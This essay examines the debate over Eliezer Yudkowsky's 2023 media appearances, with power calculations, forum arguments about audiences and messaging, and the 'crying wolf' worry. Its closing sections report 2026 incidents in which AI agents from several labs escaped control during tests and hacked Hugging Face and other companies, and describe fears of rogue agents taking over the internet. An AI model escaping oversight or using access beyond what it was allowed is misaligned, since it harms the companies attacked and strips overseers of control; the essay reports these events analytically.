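Detecting three points takes a lot of people. Suppose half of the control group answers yes, and the researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 53 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. The number needed in each group is

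n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.47) / 0.03² ≈ 4,350,

or about 4,400 to be safe. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of success. Three groups would need about 13,000 people who complete the follow-up. If 30 percent dropped out, close to the share lost between the two surveys at Harvard, the researcher would have to start with almost 19,000. With the Observatory's 50 people per item, the same calculation gives a smallest reliably detectable difference of about 28 points.

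A change of three percentage points is worth detecting because it would amount to 54,000 people if each of the Fridman interview's 1.8 million YouTube views came from a different person. A large enough sample is feasible, since YouGov questioned more than 20,000 adults in one day that April, though getting people to watch a clip and come back weeks later costs more than asking a single question. Asking the question before the clip as well could save money, because about half as many participants would be enough if the answers before and after had a correlation of 0.7. But the first question might put the subject in participants' minds, as it may have in the Observatory's studies.

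Running the experiment now would not show how people would have responded in 2023, because many volunteers would already know Yudkowsky or have opinions about AI, and the other advocates are much better known than they were then.

Even in 2023, the experiment would have missed some of the people the critics cared about most, because a sample of the public contains hardly any officials, AI researchers or reporters. Researchers have to survey these groups separately, as *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) did with local officials in 2022 and 2023. Field emailed 1,090 experts and got 111 responses. At that rate, a three-group experiment would require about 130,000 emails to detect a three-point difference. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about 390 experts per group, or more than 11,000 emails. For reporters, an average may be the wrong thing to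 measure, since a single reporter, Peter Doocy, brought the TIME article into the White House briefing room.

Volunteers who watch an assigned clip also differ from people who choose a three-hour podcast, hear about it from a friend or see only a mocking tweet. Rare reactions would barely affect the averages. If one listener in 10,000 became a safety researcher, a group of 4,400 would probably contain none.

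## Why the dispute was not settled

People on LessWrong and the EA Forum wanted different things from Yudkowsky's appearances, so even a perfect experiment would not have settled the dispute. Some wanted the public to hear about the danger, while others wanted recruits, the respect of AI researchers or new laws. One interview can help with some of these goals and hurt others.

### What counts as success

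In their argument about the TIME article, lilly and jacquesthibs could both have been right, because lilly was thinking of ordinary readers and jacquesthibs of sympathetic people who wanted to use AI. Even a complete record of everyone's reactions would not have shown which group mattered more.

The same thing happened in the replies to *Please Be Serious*, where Kuperman wanted a spokesman who would appeal to the general public, and the commenter who brought up Richard Stallman cared more about attracting unusual recruits. Even if they had agreed on who liked Yudkowsky, they could still have disagreed about whether he should appear in the media.

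Yudkowsky may have worried less about annoying experts with his interviews because he found the general public more reasonable about extinction than educated elites. Michael Vassar told Cade Metz in October 2025, in a conversation that Davis published, that he and Yudkowsky had both found this. Vassar said cab drivers and people in stores had a strong intuition that humanity shouldn't wipe itself out, while elites tended to shrug it off as part of the cycle of life. He gave this as the reason for the 2025 book.

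The economist Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, judged Yudkowsky by his effect on policy. In early 2026 he appeared on Doom Debates, a podcast hosted by Liron Shapira, who largely shares Yudkowsky's views. In the episode, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Smith described Shapira's and Yudkowsky's record in getting governments to make AI safer as "nil".

Smith said officials don't take drastic action against things that have never happened. His complaint was not about Yudkowsky's hats or jargon, and he said it would hold even if Yudkowsky were completely right and explained himself perfectly. As an example, he said anyone could have worked out how explosive fertilizer was before Timothy McVeigh's bombing, but the government started watching who bought it only after a bomb had killed people. He therefore expected a clearer warning about superintelligence to make officials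 less likely to act. He advised Shapira to begin with something closer to their experience, such as a terrorist using today's AI agents to make a virus, and to bring up superintelligence only once that had scared them. He also said people in Washington always ask him first whether he is with "the Yudkowsky people".

Shapira accepted that Smith might be right about how to talk to officials. But he thought nearly everyone's p(doom) was far too low, and he didn't see how good policy could happen until that changed. He also said that some people in Washington supported MIRI's message, including some who weren't yet comfortable saying so in public. Smith answered that Shapira would never get people's estimates high enough and was failing at something the survival of the species might depend on.

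Shapira was trying to change beliefs and Smith wanted laws, so Shapira could have succeeded by his own standard while Smith's count of laws passed stayed at zero. Smith had better access to policymakers, since Shapira admitted that he doesn't really talk to people in Washington. But a LessWrong commenter on the Hendrycks paper thought that Yudkowsky's abstract arguments had "kinda worked", because many people in the policy world now put p(doom) above 10 percent. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, mentions that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress that January. Smith could accept all this and still count zero, because none of it is a law. But he didn't compare that count with anyone else's, and it would look less damning if gentler advocates had also got no laws passed.

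### How many listeners a researcher is worth

People who agree on which outcomes matter can still disagree about the total. Take an invented example. An interview reaches a million ordinary listeners and raises the share who take AI risk seriously by 2 percentage points, which wins over 20,000 people. It also reaches 10,000 AI researchers and lowers the share among them by 10 points, which loses 1,000. By head count the interview gained 19,000 people. But if each researcher counts for as much as *w* listeners, the total is

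20,000 − 1,000*w*,

which falls to zero when *w* is 20 and is negative for anything higher. Someone who thinks a researcher is worth five listeners will call the interview a success, and someone who thinks a researcher is worth fifty will call it a disaster.

No survey can determine *w*, because it depends on how a person expects the problem to be solved. Researchers matter little more than anyone else if voters are going to push governments into slowing AI down, but they matter a great deal if the solution has to come from inside the laboratories. People on the forums routinely used such weights without stating them. The critic who thought one hostile tweet probably mattered more than all the Reddit comments was using one, and so was the defender who dismissed the tweet because it had only 50,000 views.

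There is some reason to give a few researchers a very high weight. *So where's this AI thing going*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, says the Overton window was shifting with statements from insiders. It mentions one by OpenAI's chief scientist and another by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who warned of extinction when he resigned from Anthropic. A critic could conclude that Yudkowsky should have been more careful not to irritate such people in 2023. A defender could reply that insiders were speaking out three years later anyway, so the irritation can't have done lasting harm. Neither knows how many more insiders would have spoken, or how much sooner, if Yudkowsky had been more tactful.

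### What someone who expects to lose will risk

In a reply under his own post, Kuperman wrote, "Maybe Yudkowsky thinks we are already doomed, but I do not". Disagreement about whether we are already doomed can alone lead two people to opposite conclusions about the same appearance.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two people agree a dramatic public appeal has a 5 percent chance of bringing about a halt that saves everyone. The first expects quieter work to save humanity only 1 percent of the time. Even if a failed appeal ruined that work completely, making the appeal would raise the chance of survival from 1 to 5 percent. The second expects quieter work to succeed 85 percent of the time and thinks a failed appeal would lower that to 80. For this person, making the appeal gives

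0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 80 = 81 percent,

which is worse than 85. The second person should make the appeal only if failure would cost less than about 0.8 of a percentage point.

In the thread on Yudkowsky's article, RobertM thought the proposals might be roughly right even if the risk was only 10 to 20 percent, and said titotal would have to do the calculation to show otherwise. At 10 percent, titotal still thought the proposals were highly unlikely to be right. Neither did the calculation. They would first have had to agree on how much a halt would help and how much harm a failed demand would do, and most of their argument was about those two questions.

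However, a high p(doom) doesn't necessarily lead someone to write an article like the one in TIME. The commenter on the Hendrycks paper said that if they held Yudkowsky's views, they would have focused on tests that expose dangerous behavior in AI systems, used the results to convince technical people, and then had those people convince governments. Smith and Shapira, whose estimates were about 10 and 50 percent, agreed that the gap hardly affected the direction policy should take. They disagreed about tactics because they had different ideas about what gets officials to act.

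### Whether reputation is the right test

Some people thought it was a mistake from the start to judge a warning by its effect on anyone's reputation. If a warning is a duty, evidence from comment sections and polls has little bearing on whether Yudkowsky should have given it. Wil Perkins predicted in the TIME thread that talk like Yudkowsky's would lead to terrorism against data centers or AI developers, and that this would discredit AI safety. Daniel_Eth called the prediction overconfident, but also said that people must be able to discuss serious problems without letting such worries dictate public policy. The attack on Sam Altman's house three years later could not settle their disagreement, because Daniel_Eth had already allowed that the talk might somewhat raise the danger to individuals and thought people should be free to talk anyway. Smith took nearly the opposite view, that a speaker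 should decide which policy is needed and then tell officials something that makes them more likely to adopt it.

### The fear of crying wolf

Several people made a prediction in 2023 that later years could test. Brian Tomasik feared a "boy who cried wolf" effect, where a few quiet years would make it harder to raise the alarm again.

Later that year another EA Forum user developed the idea in more detail. This user thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away. The user imagined that by 2028 AI would have brought benefits and some ordinary harms, and that the scientists and politicians who had talked about extinction would look rather silly, just as the dangerous period was beginning. The user advised people to say openly that such AI might be decades away, not to gloat about winning the public debate, and to stay on good terms with researchers who study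 AI's present harms, because in five years those researchers would probably seem to have been right.

Someone replied that AI would be so impressive by 2033 that few people would accuse anyone of having cried wolf. The user called this a strong counterargument. A third person thought impressive AI would make matters worse, because people who enjoy a technology and see no disaster conclude that it's harmless. A fourth expected enough alarming incidents, such as a suicide that a chatbot had apparently encouraged, to keep the public from ever seeing AI as risk-free.

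For a while the pessimists seemed to be right, because public concern fell in YouGov's polls between 2023 and the end of 2024. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the reporter Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended.

An EA Forum writer who doubted this asked people on Twitter for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had already failed. Nobody produced one that met the writer's standard, though fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were on the writer's side of the debate. Yudkowsky's name came up more than once, but the TIME article gives no date for the end of the world, and he has repeatedly refused to give one. The writer thought this refusal was either to his credit or a cop-out. A listener in *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*,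 the LessWrong thread on the Fridman interview, had already doubted that anything could prove Yudkowsky wrong in his lifetime. People can lose patience with a warning before it has failed, and they may lose it sooner if the warning has no date.

The blog worldspiritsockpuppet defends repeated alarms by arguing that if losing the flock to a wolf is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm, then it is worth responding to up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. That holds if the villagers still respond to the hundredth alarm, but Tomasik worried that they wouldn't.

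People also disagreed about whether a failed prediction damages a movement's credibility much. A commenter on the correspondence that Davis published feared that if language models were not the superintelligence Yudkowsky had warned about, the movement would deserve to lose credibility, even though superintelligence might arrive five or fifteen years later. Another wished that someone prominent would predict a long wait while still saying that superintelligence would kill everyone, so that somebody would have credibility left. But this commenter wasn't sure that credibility works that way. Vassar made a similar point to Metz about the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had sounded ridiculous and then come true. Vassar said that people rarely hear about Kurzweil now, while Yudkowsky became famous much faster without a comparable record.

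### What happened in 2026

The quiet years ended in late July 2026, when OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), an article in the left-wing magazine The Nation, lists later disclosures: Anthropic's agents had hacked four companies, Meta's had hacked one, and OpenAI had to admit that its agents had also hacked a German wiki.

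On 12 September the heads of four leading AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that rogue agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months, and that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis agreed with him about the pace. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further and outlaw the most advanced AI. Legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to keep it in session so that they could act. The legislators' sudden interest fits Smith's theory that officials act once a small version of a danger has occurred.

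None of this looks like the embarrassment that the EA Forum user imagined for 2028, although 2028 is still to come. But it doesn't show that Tomasik was wrong about how people behave. His forecast depended on several years passing without anything very bad happening, but by the fourth summer AI agents were breaking into companies.

Many people were still not persuaded. On the day Futrelle's article appeared, Lennard (2026) argued in the Intercept article *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. In November, Wennerberg (2026) described in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, where the audience laughed when Wennerberg asked why people who fear extinction have so little to do with people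 who protest against data centers.

The complaints about the newer messengers were often the reverse of those about Yudkowsky. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and Wennerberg thought he sounded as if he were sharing a fun fact. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris saw perhaps a 20 percent chance that misaligned AI would end normal life within a year, and Wennerberg thought he had buried the threat under dry qualifiers. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that Coxon hadn't said what anyone should do about it. Yudkowsky had said exactly what to do, and people were still angry about it years later. Some of the resistance he met in 2023 may therefore have been to the message, and any speaker would have faced it, though he could still have made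 it worse.

The events of 2026 are much better evidence about the danger of AI than about the effect of Yudkowsky's interviews. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an EA Forum post, is by someone who works for an AI safety organization and used to put p(doom) between 5 and 15 percent without quite believing it. Yudkowsky's "A List of Lethalities" had frightened the author in 2022, but his 2025 book seemed increasingly silly. The Hugging Face hack changed that. The agents had looked for whatever would help them reach their goals, and the author wrote that instrumental convergence no longer seemed theoretical.

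The post mentions none of Yudkowsky's 2023 appearances and is compatible with both sides of the dispute. A defender can say that he prepared the author to understand the hack, while a critic can say that he had made the danger sound silly until the hack made it feel real.

Smith's change of mind is even harder to use as evidence. He had put the risk of human extinction at 0.1 percent and the risk of civilization collapsing at perhaps 1 percent, and by early 2026 he put the risk of either at about 10 percent. Shapira asked whether Yudkowsky deserved some credit for having seen progress toward AI agents in 2023. Smith said his opinion of Yudkowsky had instead gone down. He had spent years thinking about the alien superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom described, found it implausible, and so neglected the danger he now feared most, a person ordering obedient agents to make a deadly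 virus. This is a real complaint about Yudkowsky's influence, but Bostrom shares the blame, and the scenario is one Yudkowsky had been describing since long before 2023.

Earlier incidents with rogue agents had lowered Smith's estimate of the chance of doom, because an agent that disobeys might also refuse to make the virus, and because people can learn of the danger from a small accident before a large one happens.
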